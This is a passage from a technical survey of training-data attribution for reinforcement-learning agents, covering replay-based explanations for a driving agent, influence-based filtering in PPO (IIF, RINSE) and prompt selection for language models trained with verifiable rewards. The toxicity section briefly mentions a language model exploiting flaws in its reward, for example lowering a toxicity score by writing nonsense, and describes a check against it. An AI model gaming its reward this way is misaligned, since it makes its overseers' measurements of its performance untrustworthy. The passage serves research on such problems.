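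The first claim doesn't fully hold in the original paper either. In its tables, removing a cluster raised the estimated value in two of eight cases in Seaquest and three of ten in HalfCheetah.

For the third claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how far each state was from the trajectories that supposedly explained the decision there. On a larger grid with 300 trajectories, the distance averaged more than six for most states. They also found that removing the attributed cluster in the original example left the agent with no preference among its four possible moves. The cluster therefore explains why the agent preferred to go right, but not why it went right instead of, for example, up.

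In the repeated human study, about 72.5% of 20 participants picked one of the method's trajectories. Two of the four options were the method's, so guessing would have given 50%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered the sample too small to confirm the claim.

In Seaquest, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that removing a cluster changed between 0 and 38% of actions, compared with about 90% in the original study. They had trained their agents for less time and used a newer version of the game, so the difference shows how much the explanations can depend on details of training, but not which figures are right. They also criticize the method for attributing each decision to just one cluster, when several may have contributed.

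### Shorter segments and competing goals

A cluster of long trajectories can contain many different behaviours, which makes it a vague explanation. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) instead divide trajectories wherever the agent's behaviour changes. A neural network turns short sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes, and a clustering algorithm groups codes that resemble each other or often occur in succession. In Seaquest, the resulting behaviours included moving left, moving downwards and filling up with oxygen.

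The printed clustering formula adds the squared distance between two codes to their similarity, so codes that are further apart count as more similar. The accompanying text describes the opposite, which Rishav and colleagues presumably intended.

One method explains an action by training a separate behaviour-cloning model on the segments for each behaviour and finding the model whose prediction is closest to the agent's action. This identifies the behaviour that the action resembles, but it doesn't show that the agent learned the action from those segments. An agent might still move left if every segment labelled "moving left" were removed from its training data, because it could have learned to do so from other segments. Only retraining the agent without the labelled segments could test this.

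Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, do retrain, using agents with two goals. They record a trained agent and cluster 20-step pieces of its behaviour. They then train a smaller imitator on all the recordings and, for each cluster, another imitator with that cluster left out. In one experiment, HalfCheetah had to give equal weight to speed and saving energy. Removing a cluster of short, slow hops raised the reward for speed by 34% and lowered the reward for saving energy by 15%, so these hops appear to be how the agent saved energy.

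However, this method explains the imitator, which can differ from the original agent. For a simulated swimmer, the imitator trained on all the recordings earned 36% more reward for speed than the agent it copied. Differences of that size make the effects of removing clusters hard to interpret, because many of those effects were smaller.

### A mask for each experience

Retraining is even less practical for an agent with a replay buffer, which may hold a million experiences. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PIToD, a method that avoids retraining by preparing for deleting experiences during the original training run. PIToD adapts a supervised learning technique from *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020).

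Each experience $i$ gets a random *mask* $m_i$, a list of zeros and ones that switches off about half of the network. Whenever the agent trains on that experience, only the other half learns from it. To approximate deleting the experience, the analyst flips the mask to $w_i = 1 - m_i$ and runs the half that was switched off. The estimated influence is

$$L(Q_{w_i},\pi_{w_i}) - L(Q,\pi),$$

where $Q$ is the network that estimates action values, $\pi$ is the policy, and $L$ is any measure of how well they do. Hiraoka and colleagues used measures such as the return, but an analyst could also use the probability of a particular action.

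The agents learned poorly when masks switched single parameters on and off, so Hiraoka and colleagues built each policy and value function from 20 small networks and used masks that switch whole networks on or off. They also found that single experiences had negligible influence on performance, so they gave one mask to each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences. An earlier version, *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023), used a separate mask for every experience and took less than 10 milliseconds per estimate on average. Grouping makes the effects easier to detect, but it gives little information about which event in a group led to a particular decision.

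To check PIToD's accuracy, Hiraoka and colleagues tested whether the half of the network that trained on a group of experiences handled them better than the other half. They used four simulated walking and running robots. For value estimates, the trained half did better on more than 90% of experiences. For the policy, the figure was above 70% for a one-legged hopper and above 90% for a humanoid, where chance would give 50%. This fairly easy test shows that the masks keep some information separate, but not that the scores match the effects of deleting experiences and retraining.

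PIToD took about 140,000 seconds, or 1.6 days, for 300 rounds of training with the humanoid. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that retraining without each group would have taken about 462 days.

They also used the scores to repair agents. From ten training runs per robot, they took the two with the lowest returns and applied the flipped mask that raised the return most. For the hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. They separately repaired the value estimates in the two humanoid runs with the largest errors, reducing the average error from about 30 to 20 on their scale. Some of the experiences that lowered returns showed the robot stumbling or falling.

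These gains may not all come from deleting bad experiences. Each flipped mask selects a random half of the 20 networks, and the best of many random halves may do better than a poor full policy regardless of what data each half learned from. Comparing the repaired agents with the best of an equal number of masks not tied to any experience would separate the two explanations. Finding the best mask also took up to three million extra simulator steps, which would be impractical on a real robot.

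Another experiment shows that the estimated influence of an experience depends on the measure used. Halfway through training, Hiraoka and colleagues gave agents 5,000 experiences whose rewards had the wrong sign and were 100 times too large. In seven of eight environments, these experiences stood out for their influence on how the agents learned values. But they appeared helpful when measured by the accuracy of the value estimates. Hiraoka and colleagues suspect that the false rewards made it harder for the agents to learn from their other experiences.

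Masks also can't isolate a group completely. Any two masks agree on about half of their entries, so flipping one group's mask also removes part of what the agent learned from other groups. The proof that flipping works assumes that the networks switched on for an experience learn almost entirely from that experience, but with 300 groups and 20 networks, each network learns from about 150 groups.

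Finally, the masks change the agent under study. When Kobayashi and colleagues added them to an image classifier, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, although extra regularization raised it to 91.3%. PIToD therefore explains an agent trained with masks and can't be used after an accident to investigate one trained without them.

### Replaying a driving agent's log

The experiments in *D'BEAST* involve neither masks nor approximation, because the agent is simple enough to replay its training exactly. The agent drives a simulated car around a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It has no neural network, only a table with one value $Q$ for each combination of state and action, which it updates by

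$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the term with $\gamma$ drops out if the episode ends. Because the researchers recorded every transition and step size, they can start from the same initial table, leave out any update and recalculate the others in order. If they leave nothing out, they get exactly the table that the original training run produced.

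They count an update as a *bad experience* if the log shows a safety event, whatever the total reward. Leaving the road costs 100 points and ends the episode. Minor events, such as touching the edge of the lane, cost 1 point and let the episode continue. The researchers replayed each stage of training twice, once without the bad experiences and once with the experiences but without their penalties. They then tested each version of the agent from 40 starting positions:

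| Training stage | Goals with all experiences | Bad experiences removed | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full-task stage, the replays altered only the final 1,200 episodes, so the agent kept whatever it had learned before then, but it still never reached the goal.

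Removing only the penalties was sometimes worse than removing the experiences entirely. An agent that cuts a corner still earns points for the distance it covers, so without the penalty, training on that experience can make cutting the corner look like a good choice. If the whole experience is removed, the agent learns nothing from it.

The penalized experiences therefore helped the agent drive. But Hiraoka and colleagues improved a robot's return by removing groups of experiences, some of which contained falls, so an experience with a bad outcome can either help or harm an agent.

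Part of the collapse in the full task may come simply from changing so much of the log, since 22% of the updates in those 1,200 episodes were bad experiences. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with removing the same number of ordinary updates. They also trained the agent only once per stage.

### Why the car braked left

To explain individual decisions, the researchers took cases where the original agent reached the goal and an altered agent failed. In each case, they searched the altered agent's last ten decisions for the latest one where the original agent would have acted differently. Removing duplicates left 47 decisions. For each decision, the original agent's choice is the fact and the altered agent's choice is the foil.

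They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would make the original agent abandon its choice if the experiences, or just their penalties, were removed. They found such a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 the agent switched to exactly the failing agent's action. The median group contained a single experience. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier bad experiences from trying the foil in the same state. In 15 others, it consisted of bad experiences in the state the foil leads to.

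In one case, the agent braked and steered left instead of driving straight with the throttle on. The explanation was a single event in training episode 435, when driving straight in this state took the car off the road. The resulting update lowered the value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53.

The update formula shows why. If we ignore the small ordinary reward, a fall of 9.12 implies a step size of about 0.064. The 100-point penalty accounts for about 6.4 of this fall. The remaining 2.7 comes from the episode ending, which removed the future reward the agent had expected from driving straight.

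Later updates reduced both effects but did not erase them. The table shows how much more the fully trained agent valued braking left than driving straight:

| Training log | Margin for braking left | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.14 | Brake left |
| Event kept, penalty removed | 0.48 | Brake left |
| Event removed | −1.49 | Drive straight |

The event shifts the margin by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66 points, or about three quarters, and the other 1.97 come from the episode ending and the ordinary reward for that step. The agent would have braked left even without the penalty. A developer who saw only the effect of removing the whole event might wrongly conclude that the decision depended on the penalty.

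The researchers also tested whether these decisions affect the outcome of a drive. They let a failing agent drive up to the decision and then handed control to the original agent. The original agent reached the goal in three of nine valid trials. In the other six, it took over one to four steps before the car left the road, which was too late to recover. Without the explaining experiences, it failed in all nine trials.

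In its own driving, the original agent passed through the state in question in only 38 of the 140 cases from which the researchers drew the 47 decisions. The explanations therefore mostly concern what the original agent would have done if it had followed the failing agent's path.

### More than one explanation

Finding experiences whose removal changes a decision doesn't rule out other explanations. Suppose an agent prefers braking to driving on by 1 point, and each of three earlier crashes contributes 0.6 points to that preference. Removing one crash leaves the agent braking, but removing any two makes it drive on. Each of the three possible pairs is then an equally small explanation, and no single crash is necessary or sufficient for the decision.

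The driving experiments contain a similar ambiguity. For 26 of the 47 decisions, the log also contained unpenalized attempts at the foil in the same state. Removing these instead of the bad experiences changed the agent's choice in 6 of the 26. The search could not have found these alternatives because it considered only certain groups of bad experiences. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed a decision, but this is a weak control because most entries in a table don't affect one another.

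An explanation can also be small because the agent's two best actions had almost equal values. In the full task, the median gap between the two highest action values was 0.009 points, so a tiny change could often reverse the choice. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the agent settled by the order of the actions in its list. An explanation should therefore report this gap as well as the experiences, as the example of braking left does.

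Exact replay is hard to extend to larger agents. In a neural network, each update changes parameters that affect many states, and testing each candidate group would require another long training run. Like any replay of a fixed log, the method also can't show what the agent would have tried without the crash. The researchers suggest using small tabular agents to check approximate methods, since the right answers are known for those agents.

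In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) explain why an agent chose one action over another without removing any past experience. Alongside the agent, they train models that estimate how strongly each source of reward or penalty affects each state. If the agent goes down and a user asks why it didn't go up, the system compares these influences along the two routes. From this comparison, the user can learn that the other route passes close to a hazard, but not which past event led the agent to avoid it.

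## Tracing an agent that gathers its own data to its rollouts

The driving agent's log could be replayed exactly because the agent learned a simple table. Agents trained with PPO use neural networks, and each record they train on may affect every later policy and rollout. Hu and colleagues handle this by studying one round of training at a time, while *RL-IF* follows a record's effect over several rounds.

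### One round of PPO

In most of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the agent begins each round by taking 2,048 steps and storing a record of each, including the action's log-probability and estimated advantage. The algorithm goes through these records ten times in batches of 64, making 320 updates, and then discards the records.

The advantage estimate depends on how much better or worse things went than the value function $V$ predicted. The surprise at step $t$ is

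$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the estimate adds up the surprises from that step onward, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

These estimates can be badly wrong early in training. In the blood-pressure example, the true value of low pressure under the always-fluids policy is −1.25. If fluids work within the hour, the episode ends and the advantage is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25. But if the value function still estimates the value of low pressure as −0.5, the same successful treatment has an estimated advantage of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so PPO makes it less likely.

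The stored log-probability lets the algorithm limit each change. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the recorded action under the policy being trained, divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximizes the average over the records of

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where clip keeps $\rho$ within the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a record of a good action that had a probability of 0.5 stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.6.

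### Scoring the records of one round

In their conference talk, Hu and colleagues ask which experience is most helpful or harmful for "the agent's current stage of training". They measure this with two targets. The first is the log-probability of one action in one state, such as slowing down behind another car:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The second is a stand-in for the expected return. Estimating the return itself from rollouts is noisy, so they use

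$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

which rises when better-than-average actions become more likely. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, so the round's own records can serve as the test data and the agent needs no extra rollouts.

The score of record $i$ is TracIn restricted to one round:

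$$I_i = \sum_{j:\,i\in\text{batch } j}\nabla f(\theta_j)^\top\,\nabla L_i(\theta_j),$$

where $L_i$ is the record's term in the PPO objective. A positive score means that training on the record pushed the target up. The calculation stops at the end of the round, so it ignores both later updates and later rollouts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

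Before the round's first update, $\rho$ is 1 and each record contributes the gradient $u_i = \hat A_i\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. The gradient of the return target is the average $\bar u$ of these contributions over all the records, so a record's score for that target is $u_i^\top\bar u$. A record scores well if its gradient points in the same direction as the average.

Suppose a driving agent brakes or accelerates with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of braking. Four records have an average pull of 0.375:

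| Action | Estimated advantage | Pull towards braking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | +2 | +1 | +0.38 |
| Brake | +1 | +0.5 | +0.19 |
| Accelerate | −1 | +0.5 | +0.19 |
| Brake | −1 | −0.5 | −0.19 |

The last record has a negative score because it conflicts with the others. Removing it should help if its advantage estimate is wrong, but the method would still mark it as harmful if its estimate were the only correct one of the four.

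Hu and colleagues argue that the average is reliable as long as PPO is improving the policy, even if many individual estimates are wrong. This fits their results in Highway, a simulated motorway task, where ordinary training made the agent worse in round 9 and removing that round's records with negative scores did not help.

### Wrong advantage estimates

Hu and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring records in two small navigation tasks to find out what makes a record harmful. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In many of the most harmful FrozenLake records, a bad move had a positive advantage estimate or a good move had a negative one. In MiniGrid, they found harmful records in which a turn away from the goal had a positive estimate.

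In FrozenLake, the harmful records often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and a large error when compared with more accurate estimates, which came from averaging the results of many rollouts from the same state and action.

This suggests a simpler filter that removes records with such errors without calculating influence. It worked about as well as filtering by influence in FrozenLake, but in MiniGrid it did no better than ordinary PPO, and sometimes worse. The simple filter estimated the true advantages from repeated visits to the same state within one round, and such visits are rare in MiniGrid. Wrong advantages therefore seem to explain much of the harm in FrozenLake, but the evidence for larger problems consists mostly of examples.

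### Three phases as a behaviour forms

Hu and colleagues used the action target to study how an agent in Highway learned to slow down when close behind another car. The records with the most positive influence changed during training:

1. At first, they showed the agent slowing down with a positive advantage estimate, or doing something else with a negative one. The traffic situation made little difference.
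2. Later, the most influential records followed the same pattern but came from similar situations, with the agent close behind another vehicle.
3. Once learning had nearly finished, most scores were close to zero and the situations no longer had much in common.

To measure the change, they calculated how much the scores of similar records differed. They divided each score by the largest one in the round, then computed the *roughness*, which is the average squared difference between the scores of two records, with more weight given to similar pairs.

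Roughness was high in the first phase and fell sharply in the second, so records from similar situations came to have similar scores. The same happened in Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height.

However, the roughness measure divides every score by the largest one, so a single extreme record can make all the other scores look nearly equal. Roughness then falls even if similar records have unrelated scores. Shuffling the scores among the records and recalculating roughness would show how much of the fall comes from this scaling.

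### Filtering each round

Hu and colleagues first tested whether the scores identify harmful records by intervening in single rounds. They removed every record with a negative score for the return target and retrained from the policy at the start of the round. This usually raised the return, while removing a similar number of random records usually lowered it.

They then built the filter into training and called the resulting method *iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF). After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm scores the records, removes a chosen share of those with negative scores and trains on the rest. To save time, it calculates the scores only once, at the start of the round.

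Across six tasks, IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 20–67% fewer rounds. Scoring took at most a quarter of a second per round, and IIF reached PPO's best return in 29–72% less running time. Random filtering did much worse than ordinary training, so the gains didn't come merely from using less data.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Hu and colleagues tried removing several shares of the negative-scoring records and reported the best one for each task. The best share was half in FrozenLake, Acrobot and Highway, an eighth in MiniGrid and LunarLander, and a sixteenth in BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task. A negative score alone is not enough reason to discard a record. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, removing the worst eighth of the negative-scoring records saved 28% of the rounds on average, but removing all of them saved only 9%.

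### Effects that change over later rounds

A single-round score can miss later changes in the sign of a record's effect. *RL-IF* gives two examples from LunarLander, found by removing single records from training and measuring the effect after different numbers of rounds. Both records helped steady the spacecraft, but they appeared harmful over a short horizon and helpful over a longer one. The paper also found that short-horizon scores generally overestimated the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

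A made-up case with two parameters shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a record lowers the first parameter by 3 and raises the second by 1, and the target rises by 1 for each unit increase in either. The immediate effect is −3 + 1 = −2. Later training may push the first parameter most of the way back, leaving a shift of −0.6, while hardly changing the second. The effect is now about −0.6 + 1 = +0.4, so the record has become helpful.

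To predict such changes, the researchers derived a recursion. Let $\theta_t^{(j)}$ be the parameters after update $j$ of round $t$. The policy with parameters $\theta_t^{(0)}$ gathers the rollouts for that round. If $P(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a policy produces record $x$, and $\ell$ is the PPO loss, the average update is

$$\theta_t^{(j)} = \theta_t^{(j-1)} - \eta\sum_x P\big(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)}\big)\,\nabla\ell\big(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x\big).$$

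Now reduce the weight of one record $z$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a single update with batch size $b$. Immediately afterward, the parameters differ by $\varepsilon$ times

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z).$$

In every later round, the changed parameters enter the update in two places: the gradient $\nabla\ell$ and the probability $P$. The product rule gives one term for each:

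$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = (I-\eta H)\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B\,\Delta_t^{(0)},$$

$$B = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)})^\top\big].$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The first term is the *optimization effect*, or how the altered learner would respond to the same later data. It is the unrolled differentiation used for supervised models. The second term is the *sampling effect*, which arises because the altered policy gathers different data. It is zero for the rest of the record's own round, since those rollouts already exist. At the end of training, the predicted effect of removing the record is $\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Delta_T$. The researchers reverse the sign of the return target, so harmful records have negative scores.

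The formula for $B$ uses the same identity as the policy gradient, so it doesn't require differentiating the environment. Like MAGIC, the algorithm computes the scores of all the records in one backward pass through the updates.

In practice, the researchers replace $\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta)$ with $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. This measures only part of the sampling effect, because it covers changes in how the policy acts in the states it visited but not changes in which states it visits. For example, it misses that a robot with an altered policy may fall more often, so that its later data contains more records of lying on the ground.

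### How well the scores predict retraining

The researchers tested the scores on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to run. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from training that lasted two rounds. For each subset, they retrained 32 times, letting the altered policies gather new rollouts, and averaged the results. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these measured effects and the effects predicted by adding up the scores of the removed records:

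| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its correlations are low. With a correlation of about 0.2, the predictions account for only 4–5% of the variation in the ranking. Some of the rest is presumably noise, since new rollouts differ by chance, so even perfect scores might not have reached a correlation of 1. The subsets were also large. In the paper's main experiments with these robots, a round contains 4,096 records, so a subset of that size would be half of the data from two rounds. Adding up the effects of individual records is less likely to be accurate when so many are removed.

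The scores did much better when the researchers removed single records and kept the later rollouts fixed than when the agent gathered new data. With fixed rollouts, their correlation with the results of retraining was high and fell slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five, while TracIn worked well for one round only. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, also reports strong correlations with fixed rollouts. The tests with fixed rollouts and with new data differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap between them comes from the sampling effect.

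### Can the sampling effect be ignored?

The researchers conclude from the two robots that the optimization effect alone is often good enough, and they use only that effect in their filter. They also support this with a theorem. It compares the changes that later rounds make to $\Delta$ with and without the sampling effect. Over $H$ later rounds, the difference is at most

$$e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2},$$

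times the largest change that the optimization effect could make. $G$ limits the size of the loss gradients, $\Lambda$ limits the curvature, and $L_{\max}$ limits how strongly the rollouts depend on the policy. $\eta_0$ is the learning rate in the first later round multiplied by the number of updates in that round.

The bound is reassuring only if $\alpha$ is small. Over ten rounds, it allows a difference of 39% when $\alpha$ is 0.1, but a factor of 26 when $\alpha$ is 1. The theorem also requires $\eta_0\Lambda$ to be below 1 and the learning rate to fall to a half in the second later round, a third in the third, and so on.

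Ant appears to violate the last condition. Its measured curvature was about 2,400 and its learning rate was 0.0001, with at least 20 updates per round, so $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least 4.8. The theorem therefore can't explain why the sampling term made no difference for Ant.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that a score has the right sign. The bound compares the sampling effect with the largest possible optimization effect, but the optimization effect of a particular record may be much smaller. Rege proved that ignoring the change in future data can reverse the sign, using a two-round bandit in which the effect with fixed data was close to zero and the sampling effect was more than 20 times as large.

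Rege's example needed only two rounds, so the sampling effect isn't necessarily negligible just because the robot tests were short. The size of the updates matters more. The bandit had a learning rate above 1 in its second round, and one reward could change its policy drastically. PPO is designed to prevent such jumps, and Rege proved that the gap becomes small in bandits with low learning rates.

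A test on FrozenLake gives some evidence that the sampling effect can matter with PPO too. The researchers removed single records, let the altered policies gather new rollouts, and used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects after two rounds. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69 with the sampling term, 0.46 without it, and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors of the two lower figures are about 0.16, so the ranking of the three methods could change in a larger test. The learning rate was 50 times as high on FrozenLake as on the two robots, and the loss was much flatter, so later training did less to erase a change in the policy.

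Dropping the sampling term is a reasonable shortcut when the policy changes slowly and the analysis covers only a few rounds. But the near-identical scores for Ant and HalfCheetah don't show that the sampling effect was small there, because the tested term left out changes in the states visited. A direct test would remove each subset and retrain twice, once with the stored later rollouts and once with newly collected ones, and compare the results.

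### Adam instead of plain gradient descent

Both methods assume plain gradient descent, but many of the experiments use Adam, which, like AdamW, divides each parameter's update by the usual size of its gradient. Hu and colleagues used Adam for BipedalWalker and for a language model. The main experiments in *RL-IF* used it for Ant, HalfCheetah, BipedalWalker and the language model.

Adam's scaling can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the gradients of one parameter are usually around 1 and those of another around 0.01. A record changes the first parameter by −0.1 and the second by +0.02, and the target rises equally with both. The plain product is −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08, which implies that the record lowers the target. Adam divides the changes by 1 and 0.01, so they become −0.1 and +2. Their sum is +1.9, so the record raises the target.

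Deng and colleagues measured how much assuming plain gradient descent reduces the accuracy of influence scores in supervised learning with AdamW. For a small image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, scores that made this assumption had a rank correlation of 0.12 with retraining results, compared with 0.51 for scores that followed AdamW's actual updates. At ten times that learning rate, even the scores that followed AdamW's updates reached only 0.09. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the low correlation for Ant and HalfCheetah comes from the optimizer.

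### Filtering several rounds at once

RINSE, the filter proposed in *RL-IF*, works on windows of up to five rounds:

1. Train normally, and end the window early if the average return falls.
2. Use the last policy in the window as the reference, and score every record in the window by its optimization effect.
3. Remove a fixed share of the records with negative scores, usually the worst 10%.
4. Go back to the policy at the start of the window and train again on the remaining records, without gathering new ones.
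5. Start the next window from the resulting policy.

The table compares RINSE with IIF on six tasks. It shows how many rollouts and how much time each method needed to reach a target return, as a percentage of what plain PPO needed. The results are averaged over targets of 90%, 95% and 100% of plain PPO's best return, and lower numbers are better.

| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
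|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3% | 74.9% | 110.2% | 103.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7% | 45.4% | 75.0% | 63.9% |
| LunarLander | 52.6% | 49.8% | 76.1% | 89.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 74.8% | 47.1% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| Hopper | 72.2% | 63.9% | 94.5% | 88.9% |
| FrozenLake | 64.2% | 53.5% | 133.4% | 116.3% |

RINSE needed the fewest rollouts in every task. The reported average cut is 42.8%, although the values in the table average about 44%. But scoring and retraining added 62–128% to the time of each round, and RINSE took longer than plain PPO on Ant and FrozenLake. It is better suited to problems where gathering data is slow or expensive, such as training a physical robot, than to fast simulations.

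RINSE's best returns were also the highest in all six tasks, though only by a trivial margin in FrozenLake. On Ant, its average best return was 1,643, compared with 734 for plain PPO and 862 for IIF. But the 1,643 figure has a standard error of 409 and comes from only three runs.

Some of the gain could come from training twice. If a round of training makes the policy worse, RINSE ends the window and tries that update again. On Ant, RINSE did much better than plain PPO at every share of negative-scoring records the researchers tried removing, from 5% to 100%. That would be surprising if the gain depended on choosing exactly the right records. The researchers do not report whether their random-filtering baseline also trained twice. Running the whole RINSE procedure with random removals would show how much the influence scores contribute.

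Longer windows also improved the results on Ant and HalfCheetah, up to about five rounds. Beyond that, the results levelled off or got slightly worse. The researchers attribute this limit to the stored rollouts, which come from policies that differ more and more from the one being retrained.

### Making a language model less toxic

Both teams also applied their filters to GPT-Neo, an older language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model received the first 10–15 tokens of a text and wrote a 30-token continuation. It got a higher reward if a classifier judged the continuation less hateful. PPO training also penalized the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself.

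In this setting, Hu and colleagues scored a prompt together with its whole continuation instead of each token. They replaced the return target with the log-probability of the continuation multiplied by the advantage estimate at its last token, where the classifier's reward arrives. This change was important because, with the original target, the model learned faster at first but ended up no better than with standard PPO.

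IIF removed about half of the continuations in each round. That cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, because training on the data took far longer than generating or scoring it. The model matched standard PPO's results in a third as many rounds and about 17% as much time. It converged in about a quarter of the time standard PPO took, and to a higher reward.

*RL-IF* used RINSE with windows of two rounds and removed 10% of the negative-scoring continuations. It replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation to save computation, so each training step took only about 1.5 times as long as usual. RINSE reduced toxicity on the test prompts more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF.

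The comparison with IIF is less favourable to RINSE than it looks. The researchers set IIF to remove the same 10%, whereas Hu and colleagues got their large time savings by removing all the negative-scoring continuations. Comparing both filters at their best settings might show a smaller difference.

A model can also get a better toxicity score by writing nonsense. To check for this, the researchers compared continuations from RINSE's model with those from an ordinarily trained one at the same level of toxicity. RINSE's were slightly more predictable to a separate language model, with a median perplexity of 43 compared with 51, and contained more varied phrases. The filter therefore doesn't seem to have reduced toxicity by damaging the text.

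The toxicity measurements are less certain because both teams tested the models with a classifier built to detect hate speech in Danish, although the test prompts were English Wikipedia comments. It was sensible to use a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward, since a model can learn to exploit flaws in its reward. The training rewards, which came from an English classifier, also improved faster with both filters. Repeating the final test with an English classifier would show whether the text became less toxic by a similar amount.

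## Scoring prompts and answers when language models learn by reinforcement

In the toxicity experiments, a trained classifier supplied the reward. For a mathematics problem, a simple program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call training with such rewards *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* and use it to improve how language models reason.

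### Why the unit is an answer or a prompt

Writing an answer is a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each action adds one *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the next state is the longer text. The reward is zero until the answer is finished and the program checks it. A 2,000-token answer is an episode of 2,000 decisions with a single reward.

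The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a variant of PPO without a value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and answer $k$, with reward $R_k$, gets the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so the algorithm gives a decisive step and a wasted one equal credit. The whole answer is therefore a more natural unit to score than the token.

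Even a whole answer's influence is hard to isolate under GRPO. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73. Deleting one of them raises the other's advantage to 2.45. If only one answer is correct, deleting it leaves the other seven with identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. An analyst can avoid this by scoring a prompt together with all its answers. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) wanted to score single answers, so they used PPO instead.

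Agents that use tools over many turns raise a similar problem. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones in the same trajectory. *LOTAPO* (2026) estimates how much each search contributed by replacing the search and its results with a deletion marker and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changes. This form of credit assignment doesn't show which training episodes led the agent to search that way.

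### Choosing prompts with old answers

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score a prompt by how well its policy gradient matches the gradient for a set of validation problems. Computing these gradients exactly would require new answers from the current model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating a batch of answers took 320 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for the gradient calculation. Their method therefore reuses old answers:

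1. Before training, the original model writes several answers to every prompt, and a program checks them.
2. At the start of each phase, the algorithm uses these answers to estimate every prompt's gradient under the current model.
3. It does the same for the validation problems and averages their gradients.
4. It shortens the gradients by random projection and scores each prompt by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the validation average.
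5. The model trains with GRPO on the top tenth of the prompts for 100 or 200 steps. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

The estimate in step 2 has to allow for the change in the model. Importance sampling over whole answers would be far too noisy. If each of 2,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely than under the original model $\pi_0$, the answer's weight is about 440 million. Zhu and colleagues instead give every token its own ratio:

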